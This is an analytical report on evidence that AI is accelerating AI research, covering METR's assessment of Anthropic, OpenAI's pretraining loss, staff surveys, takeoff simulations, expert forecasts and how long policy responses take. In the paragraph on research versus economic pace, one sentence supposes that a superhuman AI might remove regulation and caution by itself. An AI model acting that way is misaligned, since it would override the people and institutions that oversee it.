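METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders cannot check either judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR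 took no payment, but one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private version of that document. With an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, this is statistically indistinguishable from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

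### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of that effect in three steps.

1. Capability grows through larger training runs and through better algorithms. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so algorithms must supply the whole increase. If each source used to contribute half, algorithms now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
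2. Better algorithms take both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows as before, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range becomes four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough figure is ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelve, close to Cotra's figure. Small changes to the assumptions would change the estimate a lot, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

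Step 2 assumes that researchers can partly replace experiments, with an elasticity of substitution, θ, of 1. If θ were 0.5, ten times as much labour would raise research effort only 1.8-fold, and unlimited labour could at most double it. Overall progress could then be at most 1.5 times as fast as before. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is above that limit, but the figure of 1.4 for all developers is below it. Anthropic's record is therefore strong evidence against a serious shortage of experiments only if the higher figure is right.

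Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as given and concludes that it rules out the strongest bottleneck views. On those views, faster labour growth should have made little difference while computing power grew at its old pace. He still thinks experiments could become a bottleneck later, and that algorithms may depend on ever larger training runs. He moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to accelerate after that.

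### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers and published the company's own figures. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of them: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely continuations, and the mathematics model's to a choice among 2.1.

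*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. All the models were tested on the same text, taken from OpenAI's own code. Letting a model reason before it answers does not lower its loss, so the improvement must come from pretraining.

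The factor of seven does not mean that research became seven times as fast. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by the same amount. If OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold a year and its efficiency threefold, its effective compute grew twelvefold. To keep lowering the loss seven times as fast, effective compute would have to grow more than ten millionfold a year. Under standard scaling laws it would have to grow even more, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of effective compute than the last.

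A more likely explanation is that the earlier pace was unusually slow. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. The models released between GPT-4 and early 2026 therefore cannot have improved much on GPT-4's loss. A company could produce a record like this without any help from AI if it put its new chips into other kinds of training for three years and then returned to larger pretraining runs, or if it began training on much more code.

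A model released in early 2026 came largely from research done in 2025 with that year's weaker AI systems. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and the same could be true of the break in OpenAI's record. The loss figures are good evidence that pretraining improved sharply in 2026, but weak evidence about the cause.

### Code, agents and staff surveys

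Companies have also published figures on how much their own researchers use AI. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This rate was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer.

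Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Even eight times as much useful code would not make an engineer eight times as productive. If writing code used to take 40% of an engineer's time and now takes an eighth as long, the engineer finishes the same work only 1.5 times as fast.

Spending on AI agents has risen even faster. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise over six months in the share of its research computing power that goes to running coding models internally. That share must have started below 1%, which partly explains the size of the increase. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites another OpenAI report, in which the top tenth of its researchers by AI use went from about $1,000 of agent use a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Both figures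 measure what goes into research, so they would rise in the same way if agents ran many experiments that taught the researchers little.

Patel also reports Anthropic's estimate that, as of August, Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. This measure is closer to the automation share in the growth models. But a person may still need to choose the tasks Claude leads and check the results, and Anthropic decides what counts as leading.

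Staff surveys try to measure productivity directly. LessWrong forum user wunan cites an Anthropic system card (a report that accompanies a new model) in which heavy users of AI reported a median productivity gain of twofold and a mean above threefold. Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain from its Mythos model. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research questions that figure and asks Anthropic to state exactly what its staff were estimating. Redwood would prefer an outside group to run the surveys.

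Such surveys probably overstate the gain. In May, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. In an earlier METR trial, AI tools slowed developers down even though the developers believed the tools had sped them up. People may also count time saved on work they would never have done without AI. For example, an engineer who uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of five hours has not saved five hours if the chart was not worth making by hand.

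Controlled trials, by contrast, now make AI look less useful than it is, because developers leave out some of the tasks it helps with. In February, METR (2026) reported that newer models probably speed developers up, but that its trial had become unreliable. The trial bars AI from a random selection of tasks, so developers hold back the tasks they would hate to do without it. One participant avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

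### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues derived a threshold for testing the software loop with such figures. If the return to research is 1, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by at least 15% to meet it, and their September estimate was about 9%.

In the growth equation, a return of 1 means that research effort must triple to keep the same pace after efficiency has tripled. At 15% a point, effort triples after about eight points, so the 15% threshold applies if tripling efficiency makes models about eight points better. If it made them sixteen points better, 7% a point would be enough.

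The 9% return per point comes from the uplift engineers have reported since the launch of coding agents. It is the compound growth in uplift for each point gained over the same period. For example, a rise from no uplift to fourfold over sixteen points gives about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. A twofold rise would give 4.4%. Because the estimate relies on staff surveys, all the doubts about them apply to it too.

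METR's assessment allows the same calculation for Anthropic. The company's recent trend is about 29 AECI points a year, according to dprkay, up from about 15. The table shows how much productivity grows at different returns, assuming AECI points are equivalent to points on Epoch AI's index.

| Return per point | Growth in productivity over 8 points | Over 29 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.4-fold | 3.1-fold |
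| 7% | 1.7-fold | 7.1-fold |
| 9% | 2.0-fold | 12-fold |
| 15% | 3.1-fold | 58-fold |

With a 9% return, a year of progress at Anthropic's new pace would raise productivity twelvefold, which matches the uplift its staff informally report. A 15% return would raise it nearly 60-fold, far more than anyone claims. The true return is probably below 9%, because AI was already giving researchers some help in October 2025, so productivity rose less than twelvefold over the year.

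The return is even lower if it refers to all research effort, including experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, ten times as much labour raises total effort by a factor of 3.2, or about 4% per point.

The November evidence therefore does not put the loop above the 15% threshold. Anthropic's researchers became much more productive, but its models also gained many more points than in earlier years, so the productivity gain per point stayed modest. Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the return has been rising, but the staff reports do not clearly show this. The reported gain rose from fourfold with Mythos in April to twelvefold in October, over roughly fifteen points, which implies about 8% a point. But staff may have been asked different questions each time, and a six-month average could obscure a recent increase.

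The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. At a return to research of 2.1, a figure of 9% would meet it but 4% would still fall short. Davidson thinks the recent record slightly strengthens the case for a higher return, because some of the faster progress came from research becoming easier, for instance through new kinds of reinforcement learning. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. On the central estimate, the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, but a plausible change in either number would reverse that.

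### What else could explain a faster pace

A faster pace can have causes other than the AI loop. A company may be buying chips faster, hiring more researchers, or benefiting from a one-time gain, and these explanations lead to different forecasts.

| Cause | What happens to the pace later | Data that would help identify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | It keeps rising if the loop is strong enough | Share of technical advances that AI produced |
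| Computing power grows faster | It falls back when spending slows | Training and experiment compute, month by month |
| Staff grows faster | It falls back when hiring slows | Number of researchers and how they spend their time |
| A one-off gain | It returns to the old trend from a higher level | Scores of all internal models, with the methods that each one introduced |

A recent acceleration of nearly the same size probably owed little to AI systems doing research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, arrived at around the same time. Anthropic's engineers were then still merging code at the same rate as in 2021. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found the acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The exception was a programming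 benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so its factor of 1.9 is in addition to that acceleration. But another new method could have had a similar effect in 2025 or 2026. Mythos might also have brought forward gains that would otherwise have come later. It cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests it was much larger.

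One large gain can easily look like a lasting change in pace when the record covers only a year. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, a company releases models evenly over the year, and one model halfway through brings an extra 7 points. A straight line fitted to the scores would then rise by 25.5 points a year, which is 1.7 times the normal rate. Several more models at regular intervals would show whether the faster pace had lasted. Anthropic's unreleased models already provide some evidence that it has.

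Even complete data would not give each cause of progress a single share of the credit, because the effects of the causes multiply. If a company doubles its staff and AI makes each researcher twice as productive, research effort quadruples. Removing one change takes away half of that effort, and then removing the other takes away only another quarter, so each change's share depends on which is removed first. METR's figure of 80% therefore needs a stated comparison, such as how fast Anthropic would be progressing today if its staff had only the AI tools of 2024.

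### Data that would settle more

Cunningham and colleagues name three things that AI companies could measure and share, each of which would fill a gap in the calculations above:

- The growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the company. The return to research, and so the threshold, depends on it.
- How research spending divides among people, data, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. These shares determine how much a tenfold increase in labour adds to total effort.
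- How much AI contributes to research, for instance the share of technical advances that it produces. This could replace staff members' guesses about their own productivity.

Anthropic evidently has estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, since Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw both but could not describe them publicly. OpenAI's loss record would be far more useful if it included each model's training compute, because researchers could then separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs.

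*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of metrics, including the share of research spending that goes to capital such as chips instead of labour, and how researchers divide their time. If AI is taking over research, spending should move from wages to computing power, and researchers should spend less time writing code and more time choosing problems and checking results. A large reported uplift without these changes would be suspicious, though neither change would prove that progress was accelerating. Companies could give the most sensitive figures only to auditors or government officials.

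Another useful measure is the budget at which AI agents and people do equally well on the same research problem. Agents currently do better on small budgets, and people on large ones. If that budget kept rising, agents would be taking over longer and more expensive projects, which the time-horizon tests barely cover. The problems would have to be new, since a company could otherwise train its models on them.

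A company could also test the loop directly by randomly assigning research teams to use either its newest model or last year's for a few months. Both groups would have the same access to chips and recent discoveries, so a difference in results would come from the AI. Whole teams would have to take part and include all their work, so that nobody could hold back the tasks on which AI helps most.

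## Models of the whole system and the forecasts they give

To forecast a date from measurements of the software loop, a forecaster also has to assume how chips, money and the rest of the economy will respond. Several groups have built simulations for this purpose, but the simulations couple different loops and measure takeoff between different milestones.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

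*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses an early model of the whole system, the Full Takeoff Model, to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies would profit from automating the tasks and could reorganise their work to do so within a year.

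The estimate divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, but anything from one to eight seemed plausible. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 suggests about five, and comparing brain sizes suggests about two. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the largest training run:

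effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

The three factors correspond to the software, chip technology and investment loops. At each time step, the model calculates how many tasks AI can do and then updates all three factors. As AI takes over tasks, it speeds up software and chip research. It also raises world output, part of which pays for larger training runs.

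| Version of the estimate | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple division, human investment only | 8 years |
| Simulation, human investment only | 12 years |
| Simulation with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with random inputs | 3 years |

Automation cuts the simulated takeoff from twelve years to five. Drawing the model's inputs at random shortens it further, partly because Davidson rejects inputs which imply that the AI of 2023 could already do a noticeable share of the economy's work. The remaining inputs tend to put less distance between the start and end of takeoff. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Davidson's personal range is wider, from 0.3 to 20 years, to allow for sudden jumps in ability and for delays that the model omits.

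The result depends most on the computing power needed to train AI that can do every task and on the distance from 20% to 100% automation. It depends next most on λ, which measures how much extra researchers help, and on the return to software research. A lower training requirement brings full automation sooner and makes takeoff faster. A larger distance with the same training requirement makes takeoff slower but still brings full automation sooner, because weaker AI starts helping with research earlier.

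The model leaves out training data and the delay between developing an AI system and deploying it. It also doesn't explain why investors spend what they do. Davidson instead assumes that spending on AI starts to grow faster once the world "wakes up", which he sets at the point when AI could do about 6% of tasks.

Davidson assumed that software efficiency would double every two and a half years, which is slower than the estimated past rate of tripling every year. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the Full Takeoff Model originally forecast artificial general intelligence in 2040, but with newer data on chips and algorithms it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

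Epoch AI's GATE, from 2025, uses the same basic method and gives 2034 with its median settings. It treats investment as a decision inside the model, with extra costs for expanding quickly, so it does not need a "wake-up" date. Both models start from estimates of how much computing power the human brain uses, so an error in those estimates would shift both dates. The AI Futures Project notes that neither model's developers claim to describe well what happens after AI takes over all AI research. The models are better suited to the period before that.

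### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a single year. They considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median dates were later.

The takeoff forecast behind the scenario covers only the software loop. For each step between two milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need and how much AI would speed up the work. A step that would take people ten years takes one year if AI makes research ten times as fast on average. The forecasters assumed a fixed stock of chips. With their median settings, each doubling of the speed-up took about 70% as long as the one before.

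The AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario, replaced this method in December 2025 with a model in three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole programming staff.
2. AI acquires research taste. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human AI researchers unnecessary.
3. AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence, passing superintelligence on the way.

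In this model, better coding helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so the third stage depends mainly on how fast taste improves. With median settings and no other improvements, each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 forecast.

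Unlike its predecessor, the model lets the company's computing power grow, but the forecasters set that growth in advance, so AI cannot speed it up. The model leaves out automated chip design, automated chip production and AI's effect on the wider economy. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, adjusted the results mainly to allow for these loops. The adjustment raised the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. Because chips and factories take a long time to build, leaving out these loops changes the one-year forecast little and the three-year forecast a lot.

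In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added training runs to the model, so that better software helps only after someone has used it to train a new system. This slowed takeoff somewhat. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, accounted for the missing chip loops by randomly assigning each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum. In a quarter of cases, Halstead also set a minimum of six months for steps that have to happen in sequence.

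Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led to revised forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from the report that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. A speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their August model. They therefore kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, and in half of these a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. Requiring the simulations to also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May moves the date back. Simpler extrapolations put the arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028.

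The simulations that pass this filter are the ones with the most extreme settings. Filtering this way is reasonable if the surprise came from wrong settings, but if it came from something the model lacks, such as a one-off gain, the filtered dates will be too early. Another explanation, suggested in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), is that faster growth in computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration.

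| Model | What it couples | Main omissions | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Software, chip technology, investment and world output | Data, delays in using AI | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
| GATE | The same, with investment decided inside the model | Detail after full automation | Date of full automation and its economic effects |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Software only | Any growth in computing power | Time from automated coding to superintelligence |
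| AI Futures Model | Coding, research taste and experiments, with computing power set in advance | AI's effect on chips and the economy | Dates of an automated coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence |

### A burst, a lull and a second acceleration

A single loop produces a fairly simple curve, but coupled loops with different delays and ceilings can speed up, slow down and speed up again. In the clearest example, Forethought's bumpy scenario, software gains about three orders of magnitude and then stalls.

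Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. The table assumes that the software burst lasts one year and that software then stops improving. The stock of chips at first grows 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently. Chips designed by AI take seven to ten months to reach data centres and longer to accumulate, so they raise growth to fivefold only in the third year. New factories raise it to tenfold in the fourth year, and further automation of chip production raises it to twentyfold in the fifth. The growth rates after the second year are invented.

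| Year | Gain from software | Gain from chips | Total so far | Total at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 5 |

(All figures are in orders of magnitude of effective compute.)

In the first year, AI progresses more than it did in the previous three years. In the second, it progresses at less than half the old pace, because software improvements used to supply more than half of the growth and now supply none. The lead over the old trend shrinks from 2.4 orders of magnitude to 1.5 and only starts to grow again in the fifth year. In reality, the new chips would also allow more and larger experiments, so software progress would probably not stop completely and the slowdown would be milder.

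Extrapolating from the first year alone would give 6.8 orders of magnitude of growth by the end of the second, which would be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Starting again from the second year's growth would give a forecast for the end of the fifth that is about 60 times too low. Cotra points out that if the recent acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That forecast would be about right in Forethought's rapid scenario but could be years too early in the bumpy one.

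The gradual scenario has no early burst to extrapolate from, and measurements of software alone would miss the later acceleration. Forethought notes that strategists have paid little attention to the gradual or bumpy scenarios, even though in both, significantly superhuman AI would arrive only after long delays and a large industrial expansion.

### Forecasting each loop separately

A forecaster needs separate estimates of each loop's strength, delay and automation share to tell these scenarios apart in advance. In the bumpy example, the strength and ceiling of the software loop determine the size of the burst, and the delays in chip production determine the length of the lull. A single growth rate for "AI progress" combines all of these, so it doesn't show which one would have to change for the forecast to fail.

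The automation share is the hardest to estimate because, as Chan and colleagues warn, benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI takes over in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with what OpenAI and Google report about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations imply that AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI reports and 41 times as long as Google reports. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is a delay of nearly two years at one doubling every 131 days. The delay could be longer, since Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure is growing more slowly than the extrapolations.

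Errors in these estimates are likely to be correlated. If AI is bad at tasks whose results are hard to check, it will automate less of both software and chip research. If investors lose confidence, developers will have less money for chips and for research. Suppose software, chip technology and spending together add one order of magnitude a year, and each contribution could be 0.2 higher or lower. At the central rate, crossing Davidson's distance of four orders of magnitude takes four years.

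| How the errors behave | Growth per year | Time to cross four orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.65–1.35 | 3.0–6.1 years |
| All in the same direction | 0.4–1.6 | 2.5–10 years |

Independent errors partly cancel out, so assuming independence makes the range look too narrow, especially on the slow side. Davidson therefore included correlations, with the strongest between the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment, but suspects the correlations were too strong.

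Forethought's probabilities also imply that the software and chip technology loops are correlated. It gives the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself and the chip technology loop about 65%. If the two were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one accelerates. Forethought gives only 75% for both loops working together, which makes sense if the same discoveries would make both less likely to accelerate.

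Whether earlier takeoffs would be faster is harder to judge. In the AI Futures Project's model, takeoffs that start early tend to be fast, because the same settings make AI more helpful both before and after it automates coding. But Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, points out that a late start would leave more time for chips to accumulate, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

A takeoff forecast also needs defined milestones. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people mean by a "timeline", including the arrival of a particular ability, its effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Different milestones can give different answers even in the same simulations. In Davidson's, going from 20% to 100% takes a median of 2.9 years for tasks in the whole economy but 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware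 research, because AI reaches the 20% mark earlier in research.

The pace of AI research can also differ from the pace of the economy. The table gives Davidson's median doubling times, in years, as full automation approaches.

| Time before AI could do every cognitive task | Software efficiency | Computing power per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
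| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the model, software doubles more than three times as fast as world output five years before full automation. The real difference would be larger, because the model assumes that companies use every new system immediately. Davidson generally expects AI's effects on the world to grow more slowly than its abilities. But he allows that if regulation and caution delay the use of AI until it is superhuman, it might remove those obstacles itself, and most of its effects could arrive at once.

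### Published forecasts and the loops behind them

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) whether AI progress would triple in speed. Progress counts as tripled if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in the two-year period. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8% (METR 2025).

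Both groups expected any such acceleration to come mainly from improvements made after pretraining and thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power unlikely, so they were forecasting the software loop. When asked to assume that AI could beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the groups gave similar forecasts of 20.5% and 18%.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the effects on society. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even under the assumption of a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Their main disagreement was therefore about how AI research affects the rest of the world, and better measurements of the software loop would not resolve it.

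The survey was a small pilot, and both groups' estimates now look low. Epoch AI's capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Multiplying that increase by METR's 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic gives Anthropic a pace about 3.6 times the rate before April 2024. The AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. If so, Anthropic may already be progressing fast enough to meet the survey's definition, although it would have to keep that pace for two years.

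In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. This milestone is much broader than the automation of AI research, so a forecast of 2050 is consistent with a strong software loop if AI improves slowly at work that is hard to check.

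| Forecast | Milestone | Answer | Loops it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 survey | Effective compute grows three times as fast for two years before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Mainly software |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | No single loop |
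| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 | 35–65% | Software, with computing power set in advance |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Software |

Lifland and colleagues give about even odds that their milestone will be reached within fourteen months. It is at least as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's, so different definitions cannot explain the two-decade gap between the forecasts. The panel answered in April and May, before the recent evidence, but Tadepalli argues that this evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect later dates usually doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, which METR's report does not cover. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher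 in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Patel argues for that next step in a 13 November essay. AI has made rapid progress on well-defined problems in mathematics but has shown little ability to ask new questions. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, because companies want methods that work and don't need a theory of why. Much of the progress in AI research comes from persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring fields, which AI does well.

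Critics replied that someone still has to define what counts as progress, and that a company can improve a score without improving the AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) names several measures that would be hard to game, including pretraining loss, how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, and whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that real advances tend to help in many areas. For example, researchers developed the Transformer for translation, but it also proved useful for generating images.

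Another critic, who uses AI at work every day, saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that current AI is worse than people at most jobs, but expects better AI researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. Another objection was that AI also needs better data. Patel replied that most gains in pretraining data have come from filtering text and generating artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other subjects.

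Those replies are stronger for pretraining than for the professional skills that developers now teach models by paying experts. They also don't account for the supply of chips. If ideas are plentiful but each one needs a large experiment, persistence will not help much, and Patel's date would depend on the chip loops.

Track records provide some guidance on how much weight to give each group. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. This counts against the superforecasters' lowest estimates for AI research, but 18 months of technical progress is weak evidence of how quickly AI will master every occupation.

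### Whether many parameters give false precision

A model with dozens of inputs can produce a precise-looking date even when most of its inputs are guesses. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its inputs are based on data, and AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* includes a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

The history of these forecasts supports the objection, because changes to the model moved the date for a superhuman coder more than new evidence did. The December 2025 model put this coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, up to five years later than the earlier model had. About two of those years came from a smaller effect of early automation, partly because the forecasters found they had unintentionally assumed that software progress never gets harder. New settings, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need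 for experiments each added about a year.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the previous shift toward later dates. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both used the same model, so most of the remaining two-year difference came from their own judgements about its inputs.

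In February 2026, METR published an eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. At the time, the full model's median forecast for a superhuman coder was also about 2032, so its extra detail made little difference to the date.

The AI Futures Project also offers a three-parameter model that is simple enough for anyone to check the calculation and see which number they disagree with. Suppose AI currently doubles the speed of coding, the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in spring 2028. If the gain doubles every three and a half months instead, the date moves to late 2027.

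The modellers reply that people who forecast by intuition make the same guesses without writing them down. A written model lets others find mistakes and shows which arguments matter most. The modellers also believe that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Their predictions are specific enough to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

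In August, the AI Futures Project found it encouraging that extrapolations from coding speed, task length and revenue all gave similar dates for an automated coder. This agreement is weak evidence, since the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three and admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. It would be stronger evidence if people who disagreed about the date supplied the inputs, or if the models coupled different feedback loops. Kokotajlo likewise thinks that, for takeoff speed, disputes about how to build the model matter more at this stage than evidence about any one parameter's value.

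## What the loops imply for the timing of policy

Forecasts of takeoff differ by decades, so governments and companies have to prepare without knowing the date. The loop models are more informative about how long anyone would have to respond once a loop began to accelerate. That would be months for the software loop and mostly years for the chip loops.

### How long institutions take

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took effect a year after it was introduced. This was fast, partly because legislators had already debated a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years after the Act was proposed.

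Policy changes that don't need a legislature can also take a year. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below the limits, and a revised rule covering them took effect thirteen months after the first. Anthropic, which can change its own safety policy at any time, published the first major revision thirteen months after the original.

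| Process | Dates | Months | Three-month rounds of the software loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, introduction to legal force | January 2025 – January 2026 | 12 | 4 |
| US chip export rule, first version to revision | October 2022 – November 2023 | 13 | 4 |
| Anthropic's safety policy, first version to major revision | September 2023 – October 2024 | 13 | 4 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 – August 2025 | 51 | 17 |

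When a software loop is accelerating, the later legislators begin a year's work on a policy, the more efficiency rises before they finish. In the earlier example with three-month rounds, efficiency rises 11-fold in the first twelve months, 30-fold in the twelve months starting at month six, and about 220-fold in the twelve months starting after a year. Without acceleration, it would rise about sixfold in each of these periods.

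Policy responses would probably start late, because it takes time to detect a change in the pace of AI improvement as well as to pass a law. The pace at Anthropic changed around October 2025, and METR's assessment of it appeared in November 2026. If passing a law took another year, the total delay would be about two years, by which time efficiency in the example would be 2,400 times its starting level.

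The chip loops give governments more time to act, since new designs take most of a year to reach data centres and new factories take two to three years to build. A government that noticed a wave of factory construction could change its export rules before those factories produced their first chips.

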